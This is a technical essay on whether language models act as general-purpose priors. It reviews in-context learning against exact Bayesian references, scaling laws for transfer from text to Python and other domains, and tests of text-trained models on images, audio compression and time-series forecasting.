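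A model's training data can matter more than its general strength. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7 percent and o3-mini's by 1.8 percent. A model with extra pretraining for learning from examples improved by more than 15 percent. Its advantage came from the choice of training tasks, like that of the learner that has seen many differently bent coins.

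### No prior suits every problem

The most general objection to the fifth premise comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they have not seen. For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences. Two of them start with two heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails. If all eight sequences are equally likely, a learner that has seen two heads can't do better than guess the third toss.

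The same limit holds for code length, so scaling cannot make a model a better prior for everything. A model's probabilities for all sequences of a given length must add up to 1. Compared with a uniform code, it can therefore shorten the code by 10 bits or more for at most one in 1,024 of them, and it must use longer codes for others.

In 2023, Goldblum and colleagues replied that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones. Real datasets can be compressed far more than almost all random ones, which means they have simple regularities. Language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences, even before training, and networks designed for images could compress data from apparently unrelated fields. If real domains share a bias towards simplicity, one prior can suit many of them.

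A standard way to express this bias is to give each task a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that performs it. Learning the task then adds at most ℓ bits to the learner's total loss. But the length depends on the programming language. A task that takes 10 bits in one language may take 30 in another, which makes its weight about a million times smaller. If each example provides 3.3 bits of evidence, as in the Curie prompt, the learner would need about six more examples to make up the difference. That hardly matters when it has thousands of examples, but it is decisive when it has only five.

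The reply therefore shows how general learning could be possible, but not that text provides the right kind of simplicity for a given domain. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), models of about GPT-2's size struggled to understand zero when their arithmetic training data left it out, and two open models with a billion parameters also failed. Pretraining on language did not supply the idea in advance, but it helped models learn it, since they needed about half as many examples to reach the same accuracy as models without such pretraining. Tests on images and audio examine whether text provides the right kind of simplicity for domains further from it.

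### Departures from exact Bayesian inference

The Bayesian account also assumes that a model updates its prior correctly. An exact Bayesian learner would ignore the order of a list of coin tosses, since only the counts matter. Language models often change their predictions when someone reorders the examples, so they are not exact Bayesian learners. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this adds to code length.

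They gave the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 a series of 256 symbols and compared each one's prediction of the next symbol with the exact Bayesian prediction. For coin tosses, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. For series with four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. These figures include a small correction that prevents any symbol from getting a probability of almost zero.

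After 256 tosses, however, almost any sensible method gives a good answer, so the result is weak evidence about the prior. The short sequences are more informative. After a single symbol, copying the observed frequencies would give every other symbol a probability of zero. The model assigned substantial probability to unseen symbols, as a Bayesian learner would, and its predictions, averaged over different orders, stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian ones.

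The model did worse at continuing a list of number pairs related by a noisy straight line. The excess for the next digit was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after 100. With two input variables instead of one, it was still 0.318 after 100 examples. The excess was largest when examples were scarce, which is when a developer most needs a good prior.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, gave language models a less familiar task. The models saw inputs and outputs of a hidden program and had to predict its output for a new input, or continue an output one symbol at a time. To calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for any set of examples, Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and gave shorter programs more weight.

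The Bayesian reference answered every question correctly after five examples. The models averaged 62 percent after eight, although the best reached 92 percent. The team also scored how closely each model's probabilities matched the reference, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and choosing among 0, 1 and "end" at random scores 0.5. Of 81 runs, 78 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86 percent of the questions correctly but scored only 0.33. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the reference.

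Much of this gap may not be an error. The models had no information about the programming language or the weights, so a model with a different but reasonable prior would also score badly. Most of the mismatch was over when an output would end, and the way Ozelim and Zenil selected the tasks distorted that part of the reference. But even when they scored only the zeros and ones, 69 of 80 runs did worse than random choice.

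The models' switches from correct to wrong answers are harder to attribute to an unusual prior. Examples in this test contain no noise, so a Bayesian learner never abandons the right answer once it has ruled out the others. Before then, it may drop a correct answer while it still favours a wrong program that fits the examples. The reference dropped a correct answer once for every nine questions it solved, and always recovered by the eighth example. The models did so about once for every two questions they solved, and they ended with a wrong answer on 24 percent of the questions they had solved at some point. Of their wrong answers, 41 percent copied an output from the examples.

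Post-training may cause some of this instability. In the two model families where Ozelim and Zenil could compare versions, the base model lost correct answers least often and the reasoning model most often. For the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, the count rose from 9 in the base model to 39 after instruction training and 54 in the reasoning version. A developer who plans to use a post-trained version therefore has to test how well that version learns from examples.

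## Measure what pretraining is worth in a new domain

One way to judge pretraining is to measure how much data it saves in the new domain. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) did this for models pretrained on English text and then trained on Python code. Its measure, effective data transferred, was the extra Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to match the pretrained one.

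### How to read off the saving

The team trained models of several sizes from scratch on Python datasets of different sizes, then fine-tuned pretrained models of matching sizes on the same datasets. Each run continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped falling. The table compares the two approaches for one model size, using invented losses.

| Domain data (characters) | Loss from scratch | Loss with pretraining | Data needed from scratch to match | Effective data transferred |
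|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.40 | 1.50 | 100 million | 99 million |
| 10 million | 1.90 | 1.35 | 316 million | 306 million |
| 100 million | 1.50 | 1.25 | 681 million | 581 million |
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 1.22 | 858 million | −142 million |

In the first row, the pretrained model reaches a loss of 1.50 after fine-tuning on 1 million characters. A model trained from scratch needs 100 million characters to reach the same loss, so pretraining was worth the other 99 million. In the second row, the loss of 1.35 is halfway between 1.50 and 1.20, so the matching amount of data is halfway between 100 million and 1 billion characters on a logarithmic scale. In the last row, the pretrained model does worse than the one trained from scratch, so the transfer is negative.

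The reading is least reliable where the from-scratch loss curve is nearly flat, as is also true when estimating what repeated tokens are worth. Kotha and Liang (2026) use a similar method in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They fit a curve to the losses of a reference recipe and read it only between the amounts of data they tested, which avoids extrapolation.

### From English text to Python

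Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple power law described the results well when Python was scarce:

D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and k is about 19,000.

For a model with 100 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 1,096 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7. Multiplying these by 19,000 gives roughly 200 million characters. With pretraining, the small dataset is therefore as useful as one nearly 700 times its size would be without pretraining.

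| Fine-tuning data | Transferred, 100 million parameters | Multiplier | Transferred, 1 billion parameters | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 202 million | 673 | 484 million | 1,614 |
| 3 million | 305 million | 103 | 732 million | 245 |
| 30 million | 462 million | 16 | 1,108 million | 38 |

The multiplier is the total effective data, D_F + D_T, divided by D_F, and it falls quickly as the amount of real Python grows. It can be large even when the improvement in loss is much smaller. If loss on Python fell with data as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, with an exponent of 0.095, then 673 times the data would cut the loss by about 46 percent.

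The fit covers more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. The example is near the bottom of the data range, since the smallest dataset had 100,000 tokens. Individual measurements can still differ considerably from the fitted law. The paper illustrates its method with a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters. Pretraining makes that data worth about 1,000 times as much, while the law predicts 475 times.

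Some of the benefit might have come from Python hidden in the English text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the pretraining text. To check, the team added that much Python to the pretraining text. If hidden Python had explained the result, this should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose by a factor of 4.5. The team concluded that most of the benefit was transfer from English.

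### What the two exponents measure

Under this law, making the model ten times larger multiplies the transferred data by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and using a hundred times more Python multiplies it by 100^0.18, or 2.3. This is why Hernandez and colleagues say that a tenfold larger model is worth about a hundredfold more fine-tuning data. In the table, a billion-parameter model with 300,000 characters has 484 million characters of total effective data, and a 100-million-parameter model with 30 million characters has 492 million.

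This comparison between models of different sizes works only if the same amount of effective data gives them the same loss. That was roughly true when Python was scarce, because models trained from scratch reached nearly the same loss even when their sizes differed greatly. The fine-tuned models kept improving with size, so the larger ones were better starting points.

Comparing a pretrained model with a from-scratch model of the same size can overstate the benefit of pretraining, however. In the law from *Practical Scaling Laws*, every fixed dataset has a model size beyond which larger models trained from scratch perform worse, even with unlimited compute. If the pretrained model is larger than that, a fairer baseline would be the best from-scratch model of any size.

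The team also pretrained models on an equal mix of English and code in languages other than Python. The exponent for model size stayed at 0.38, the exponent for fine-tuning data fell to 0.096, and k rose to 210,000. For a model with 100 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, these values give 773 million characters of transfer, almost four times as much as pretraining on English alone.

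Based on this comparison, the team proposed that the exponent for fine-tuning data measures how close the pretraining data are to the new domain, with a smaller value meaning closer. The measure need not be symmetric, so English could be closer to Python than Python is to English. They also suggested that the exponent for model size depends only on the architecture and the new domain. Both interpretations are plausible, but they are based on only two pretraining mixes, one kind of network and one target language. Showing that the fitted exponent of 0.18 measures distance would require testing many more pairs of domains.

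The law also leaves out the amount of pretraining data. It supports the idea that larger models make better priors, but it cannot show whether a model of fixed size becomes a better prior as longer training lowers its loss.

### When domain data is plentiful

The law applies only when data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define relative to model size. They estimate how much Python a model needs to come within 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. Data is scarce if the model is trained on at most a tenth of that amount. Above this level the law fits poorly, especially for models pretrained partly on code.

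Pretraining can hurt performance when data is plentiful. Models with about 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. The team called this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the parameters less able to adapt. However, they did little to tune the fine-tuning settings and acknowledged that better ones might remove the problem.

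Something similar happens in larger models. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of training in many languages, compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on one language from scratch with models that started from a multilingual checkpoint. The pretrained models did better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, or roughly 70 to 140 tokens per parameter. At about three characters per token, the Python result for million-parameter models works out to about 30 tokens per parameter. The experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a larger model needs far more domain data before pretraining becomes a disadvantage.

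The training recipe can also greatly change the measured value of pretraining. Kotha and Liang pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and gave them 4 million tokens from a target domain. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, running both stages under one continuous schedule used the target data 2.8 times as efficiently for instruction following, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. In the 2021 experiments, training on the smallest datasets ended before the 3,000-step warm-up did, so their value of k may be quite different from what a modern recipe would give.

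### The transfer gap

Pretraining on general text may never supply some of what a domain requires. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to measure this remainder with a formula that includes the amount of pretraining:

L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and E is the irreducible loss in the new domain. As p grows without limit, A·p^(−α) approaches zero, leaving the transfer gap, G. This gap determines how much loss remains for fine-tuning data to remove after unlimited pretraining, so a large gap means that more general text is a poor substitute for domain data.

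Barnett fine-tuned 15 training checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, each on 10 to 1,100 tokens from five datasets. The paper describes p as both tokens and steps, but the fitted constants make sense only if p counts steps of about 2.1 million tokens each.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted formula for the final checkpoint, which had seen about 300 billion tokens. One gives the fall in loss from unlimited further pretraining, with fine-tuning data held at 100 tokens. The other gives the fall from using 1,000 fine-tuning tokens instead of 100.

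| Dataset | Transfer gap G (95% interval) | E | Unlimited further pretraining | Ten times the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 (2.34–3.05) | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 (0.95–1.98) | 1.37 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 (0.44–0.86) | 1.37 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 (0.52–0.60) | 2.68 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 (0.00–0.17) | 1.76 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

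The encyclopedia's large gap makes sense because it contains biographies of people in an invented world, and no amount of web text reveals who an invented wizard's parents were. The gap may be close to zero for the mathematics papers, and further pretraining would help more than a tenfold increase in fine-tuning data.

The cat genome has a smaller gap than the textbook, even though DNA has little in common with English. Barnett attributes this to the sequence looking almost random to the model, which leaves little structure to learn from any source. A string of random digits would also have a small gap. G therefore depends on how much there is to learn in a domain as well as on how far the domain is from the pretraining text, and a small gap does not show that a model understands the domain.

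The exact values are also uncertain. Even the largest fine-tuning set had only 1,100 tokens, less than three pages of text, so it gives little evidence about the loss with unlimited data. On the encyclopedia, the formula predicted held-out runs just as well without the loss floor E, so the data barely constrain E, and a different value would change G. The formula also fails for models with almost no pretraining, where it predicts losses of more than 100 nats, although guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. The formula therefore cannot replace the from-scratch comparison in the Python experiments.

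### Diminishing returns from longer pretraining

In Barnett's formula, extra pretraining lowers the loss but leaves the fine-tuning exponent β unchanged. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that this exponent shrinks as pretraining gets longer. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text, then gave them a second round of pretraining on code or mathematics. Other runs enlarged the model instead and continued on web text. More than 450 runs led to the formula

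L = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·ln D₁) + E

where D₁ and D₂ are the tokens in the first and second rounds. A longer first round gives a better start, because D₁^(−α₁) gets smaller. But it also reduces the size of the exponent on D₂, so each further token in the second round helps less.

For models with 100 million parameters, a tenfold longer first round lowered the exponent by about 0.009 for code and 0.04 for mathematics. If the exponent for code fell from 0.060 to 0.051, ten times more code would remove 11 percent of the reducible loss instead of 13 percent. Barnett's form fitted the same runs worse, with typical errors of 0.0022 against 0.0016 for code and 0.0033 against 0.0017 for mathematics.

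Taken literally, the formula predicts that with enough second-round data, the model with less pretraining will overtake the one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover and did not clearly find it. In one test, they doubled a 0.5-billion-parameter model by copying its layers, then trained it further. A model whose first round had lasted eight times as long was ahead by 0.008 nats after 148 billion more tokens, and by 0.004 after 258 billion. The remaining difference was only about three times the estimated noise.

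Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where a model pretrained for longer performed worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was the better base model, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3 percent lower at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on general question-answering tests.

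The released checkpoints had different learning rates, which could have affected this comparison. The team therefore pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters and ended every run at a learning rate of zero. Adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage to models with longer pretraining, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Smaller changes to the parameters did less damage but also left the model less able to learn the new task.

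They saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models had about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so they may not have reached the point where the decline starts. Developers who over-train small models should take the decline seriously, but it is weak evidence about large models with moderate training.

The value of pretraining in a new domain also depends on the pretraining recipe. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems. At each learning rate, heavier weight decay during pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning. The version with the best pretraining performance was not always the best after fine-tuning, so choosing a base model by pretraining loss alone can result in a worse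 starting point.

### Newer laws and the gap at frontier scale

Later transfer laws add factors that the Python law left out. One is the number of pretraining tokens per parameter, which Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) include in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*. They adapted English and Arabic models with 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters to French. A law fitted to models pretrained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter predicted the French loss of models pretrained on 279 tokens per parameter with an average error of about 0.7 percent. A law that ignored pretraining length had an error of 3.4 percent. The best version let pretraining change both the loss floor and the exponent for French data. Versions with only one of these effects had errors of about 2 percent, which is consistent with Liew and Kato's finding that pretraining changes the speed of later learning as well as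 its starting point.

Longpre and colleagues instead give each source language its own weight. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for a Portuguese model, 10 billion Spanish tokens would count as 2 billion Portuguese ones. On new mixtures of languages, this law explained 82 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 66 percent when all other languages shared a single weight. How much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (the correlation was −0.11 across all pairs), except when the two languages shared both a family and a script. This supports the earlier suggestion that closeness between domains depends on direction. But the weights do not depend on model size, while in the Python law transfer grows with size, so the two laws cannot both hold exactly.

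The mix of pretraining text can also affect how fast a model learns. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) found that removing code or mathematics from the mix lowered the data exponent on a programming test. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) argues that earlier theoretical bounds do not fully explain why better pretrained models need fewer examples of a new task, and proposes a new explanation.

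All the evidence for these laws comes from models far smaller than current frontier systems. The largest models in the Python experiments had around a billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated to GPT-3's size and estimated that pretraining on text alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python before any fine-tuning, but they called this speculative. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) expresses a pretrained model's head start in a domain as an equivalent amount of compute, and it tested models of up to 8 billion parameters.

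*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a much larger comparison. A 200-billion-parameter model that inherited 5.69 billion parameters from its predecessor reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens. An otherwise identical model that was randomly initialized needed 21.5 billion tokens, 1.7 times as many. This comparison measures the tokens saved when training on general data, but not the ability to learn an unfamiliar domain.

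Researchers would learn little from repeating the Python experiment with a frontier model, because the training data for such models already includes enormous amounts of Python. They would need a domain they know is missing from the training data, which is hard for outsiders to establish when developers keep that data secret. When domain data is scarce, a small model trained from scratch does about as well as a large one, so researchers could save compute by using the best small model as the baseline and fine-tuning only the frontier model. They would still need access to several sizes from the same model family to test whether the exponent of 0.38 holds.

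## Test the prior outside language

Transfer from English to Python is weak evidence about transfer to pictures, sound or measurements, because Python is also text, contains many English words, and appears on web pages where programmers discuss it in English. A model trained only on text could help with these other kinds of data if some of what it has learned, such as how to continue a repeating pattern, applies to any sequence.

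Transformers trained from scratch on images or molecules follow scaling laws of the same form as language models. This shows that the forecasting method works in other domains, but it is not evidence that pretraining on text transfers to them, because those models were not trained on ordinary text. To test transfer, researchers have to give a text-trained model data from the new domain and compare it with a model that lacks the pretraining.

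### The controls

Suppose a network pretrained on text correctly classifies 68 percent of a set of small images after fine-tuning. That score alone is not evidence that the pretraining helped. The most important control is the same network trained on the same images from random weights. If the control reaches 67 percent, pretraining added one percentage point, and the architecture and the training images account for the other 67.

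Each network needs its own learning rate. A rate that suits one can ruin the training of the other, so if both use the same rate, that choice can determine which one performs better.

The test also needs a simple specialist method as a baseline, because a text-trained model can beat the same architecture with randomly initialized weights and still be useless if a short program beats both. For compression, the baseline might be PNG for images or FLAC for audio. For a daily series, it might be a forecast that repeats last week's values.

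The last control is for test data that the model saw in pretraining. Many forecasting papers use a series of monthly airline passenger totals that also appears in textbooks and online tutorials. A model that has memorized the series can reproduce it perfectly without forecasting anything. The safest check is to use data newer than the model's training text, or data generated for the test.

Some researchers instead run an ablation, removing the language model from a larger system to see whether results get worse. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that everything else has to stay fixed. A researcher who also changes the preprocessing or the tuning budget is testing a different system.

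### The same kind of law in other domains

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained decoder-only transformers from scratch on images, video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They turned an image into a sequence by listing its pixels row by row, with one token each for red, green and blue. For video, a separate network first compressed each frame into 256 codes. In each domain the loss followed

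L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the fitted floor, and N₀ and α are constants. The same form held with compute in place of N. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted formulas.

| Data | Floor (nats per token) | α | Reducible loss at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.020 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.116 |
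| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| Mathematics, harder than the training problems | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.161 |

For an 8 × 8 image, which has 192 tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters is about 4 nats above the fitted floor. If that floor is right, the model predicts these images almost as well as possible. For a 32 × 32 image, which has 3,072 tokens, the same calculation gives a gap of about 356 nats.

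Henighan and colleagues also fine-tuned their image models to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on the images themselves had levelled off near its minimum, so small reductions in the remaining reducible loss can still improve performance on a task. The mathematics results were less encouraging for general learning, because performance on problems harder than those in training depended almost entirely on performance on the training distribution, and larger models had no further advantage.

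In every domain, the best model size grew roughly as C to the power 0.7. Kaplan and colleagues reported a similar exponent for text, 0.73, which later work corrected to about 0.5. Both studies came from OpenAI in the same year, so the similar exponents may reflect a bias from shared training choices rather than a universal constant.

In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained 300 decoder-only models with 1 million to 650 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols. They fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each of five notations. The average error was 0.005 to 0.008 nats, measured only on the runs used in the fit. Across notations, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.017 to 0.059 and the exponent for data from 0.20 to 0.52, so the scaling law depends on the notation even when the molecules are the same.

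These exponents are a poor basis for planning a much larger model. With the lowest one, 0.017 for the SMILES notation, making the model 650 times larger reduces the size term by only about 10 percent. Taken literally, the SMILES fit also implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.96, so almost none of the extra compute would go into more data. For another notation, SAFE, the paper reports that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, but its printed exponents imply that this number falls.

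The molecule study also helps explain why earlier chemists disagreed about scaling. Some judged models by the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. A model with 1 million parameters already reached 94 percent after one pass over 100 million tokens, which leaves larger models little room to improve. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their models to predict physical properties, errors fell steadily with model size, but on Tox21, a toxicity test, scores for several molecular notations peaked at 16 million parameters.

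Weather models are further from language models. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, studied a Swin transformer, which applies attention within small windows of a map. The model predicts 71 atmospheric quantities six hours ahead. Subramanian and colleagues had already found that this kind of model's error on a single six-hour step follows power laws. Kiefer and colleagues fed the predictions back into the model to forecast up to ten days ahead.

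A power law relating error to compute fitted almost perfectly for six-hour forecasts. The fit was worst at around eight days, and the exponent moved towards zero as forecasts got longer. A developer who relied on the six-hour law would therefore overestimate how much extra compute would improve a ten-day forecast.

### Frozen GPT-2 on images and proteins

*Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, by Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), is the best-known test of whether text pretraining itself transfers to tasks outside language. They froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. Those layers contain nearly all of its parameters. They trained only new input and output layers, the position embeddings, and the normalization parameters that rescale signals between layers. On one image task, they trained less than 0.1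 percent of the network.

Only the frozen attention layers can move information between positions. A good score would therefore have to come largely from computations GPT-2 learned from text, or from the network's design.

The seven tasks were two puzzles with strings of bits, ListOps (nested expressions such as the maximum of a list that contains a minimum), three image classification tasks, and predicting how a protein folds. Frozen GPT-2 did about as well overall as transformers trained in full. It also beat a frozen network with random weights on six tasks and tied on the seventh. It scored 98.0 percent on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 12.7 percent on protein folds, while the random network scored 91.7 and 9.3 percent.

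The random network's scores measure how much the architecture achieves without pretraining. In another control, a network pretrained only on one of the bit puzzles reached 97.8 percent on MNIST, almost the same as GPT-2, which raised doubts about the role of language. On protein folds, however, this network scored only 7.8 percent, below the random network.

Lu and colleagues used a single learning rate for almost every task and took some of the scores for fully trained transformers from papers that had used smaller networks. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They also fixed a bug in the ListOps code that had cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets.

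With tuned learning rates, frozen GPT-2 performed worse than the same network trained from scratch on all four tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it scored 66.3 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for the network trained from scratch. The original learning rate was just below the point at which training the whole network collapses, and a lower rate would have reversed the published ranking.

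Pretraining still helped after tuning. Among frozen networks, the text-trained one remained better on every task, although its lead on MNIST shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5. When Rothermel and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters, it matched a network trained from scratch on ListOps and CIFAR-10 and was slightly better on MNIST. It was 5.8 points better on a harder version of CIFAR-10 in which the network receives a grey image one pixel at a time.

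In *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the harder version of CIFAR-10 and reached 62.0 percent accuracy. The best published score for a transformer trained from scratch was 44.2 percent, and they credited the difference to general knowledge gained from language. But their comparison lacked a control with the same architecture and random weights. Rothermel and colleagues had already tested such a model and also reached 62.0 percent, so pretraining showed no gain over it.

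In the more recent *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) placed a frozen block from a language model inside an image classifier. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 93.4 percent on CIFAR-10 but rose from 58.7 to 60.0 percent on TinyImageNet, which has more classes. The rise would count as transfer only if a frozen block with random weights did worse.

A different method worked better. Gowda and colleagues trained the classifier to treat two classes as similar when a language model gave their descriptions similar representations, which raised accuracy on TinyImageNet to 65.6 percent. Here the language model provided information about what the labels mean, which is a more ordinary use for it than processing pixels.

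### Text models as compressors of images and sound

Because log loss is also a code length, compression can test a text model on new data without fine-tuning. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) gave language models a gigabyte each of greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The parameters stayed fixed, so the models could learn the patterns in each piece only from its earlier bytes.

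| Method | Images, share of original size | Speech, share of original size |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model, 43.4 and 16.4 percent. FLAC's result on speech improved slightly, to 30.3 percent, when it received the same short pieces as the models. The largest text model beat both specialist formats with either set of figures.

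Larger Chinchilla models also did better on both kinds of data, which is more direct evidence than most that scaling on text can improve a prior for other domains. Training on text is not enough by itself, since a small transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the files. The successful models were larger and trained on more varied text, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

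Decompressing the files also requires the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so a compressed gigabyte and the model together take up about 14,000 percent of the original size. On speech, the model saves 0.093 gigabytes per gigabyte compared with FLAC, so the savings would equal the model's size only after about 1,500 gigabytes of speech.

This makes Chinchilla an impractical replacement for FLAC on ordinary collections, but it matters less for judging transfer. The parameters were fixed before testing, so they could contain a copy of the test data only if the same images or recordings had appeared in the training text. Delétang and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely.

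A more serious objection is that the result depends on the sound format. Earlier tests had used 8 bits per sample, while CDs use 16. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) tested a text-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 16-bit speech from the same collection. The model reduced the recordings to 61.0 percent of their original size, while FLAC reduced them to 57.5 percent. On 24-bit music, the figures were 93.5 percent for the model and 61.3 percent for FLAC.

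Noise probably explains part of the change. If the lower 8 bits of each sample were pure noise, no method could compress them. A method that compressed the upper 8 bits to 21.0 percent of their size would then compress the whole file to 60.5 percent, and one that compressed them to 30.3 percent would compress the whole file to 65.2 percent. This would halve the text model's lead but not reverse it.

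Even at 8 bits, Long and colleagues found that text models beat FLAC on only two collections, neither of which was the speech collection from the earlier study. They used pieces half as long, which gave the model less to learn from, and did not test a model as large as Chinchilla, though going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters brought little improvement. The earlier result is therefore less general than it first appeared.

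### Text models as forecasters

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turned forecasting into text completion. They rescaled each series, wrote its values as a comma-separated list of numbers, and had GPT-3 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 continue the list. They used the median of 20 continuations as the forecast. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, so they put spaces between the digits to make each digit a separate token. Llama 2's tokenizer already separates digits, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

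This method also gives probabilities. Two decimal places divide the scale into steps of 0.01, so if the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the digits for 0.42, the density at that point is 0.05/0.01 = 5. The team could therefore compare the model's uncertainty with that of ordinary statistical methods.

Without any training on the series, the text models had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three public benchmarks, which together contain 29 datasets. They did even better on scores that account for uncertainty. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias toward simple and repetitive continuations, which suits series with trends and seasonal patterns. They also report good results on data that could not have been in the models' training text.

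Base models that scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, also made better forecasts. But GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, and the chat versions of Llama 2 usually did worse than the base models. The team attributes GPT-4's result to its tokenizer and to post-training that distorts its probabilities. Post-training also seemed to make models less stable in Ozelim and Zenil's tests with hidden programs. A developer who wants the prior should therefore try the base model first.

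Other researchers built language models into larger forecasting systems and trained the parts around them. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined three such systems, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* They removed the language model from each, or replaced it with a single randomly initialized attention layer or transformer block, and then trained each simpler version, including any replacement layer, on the time series.

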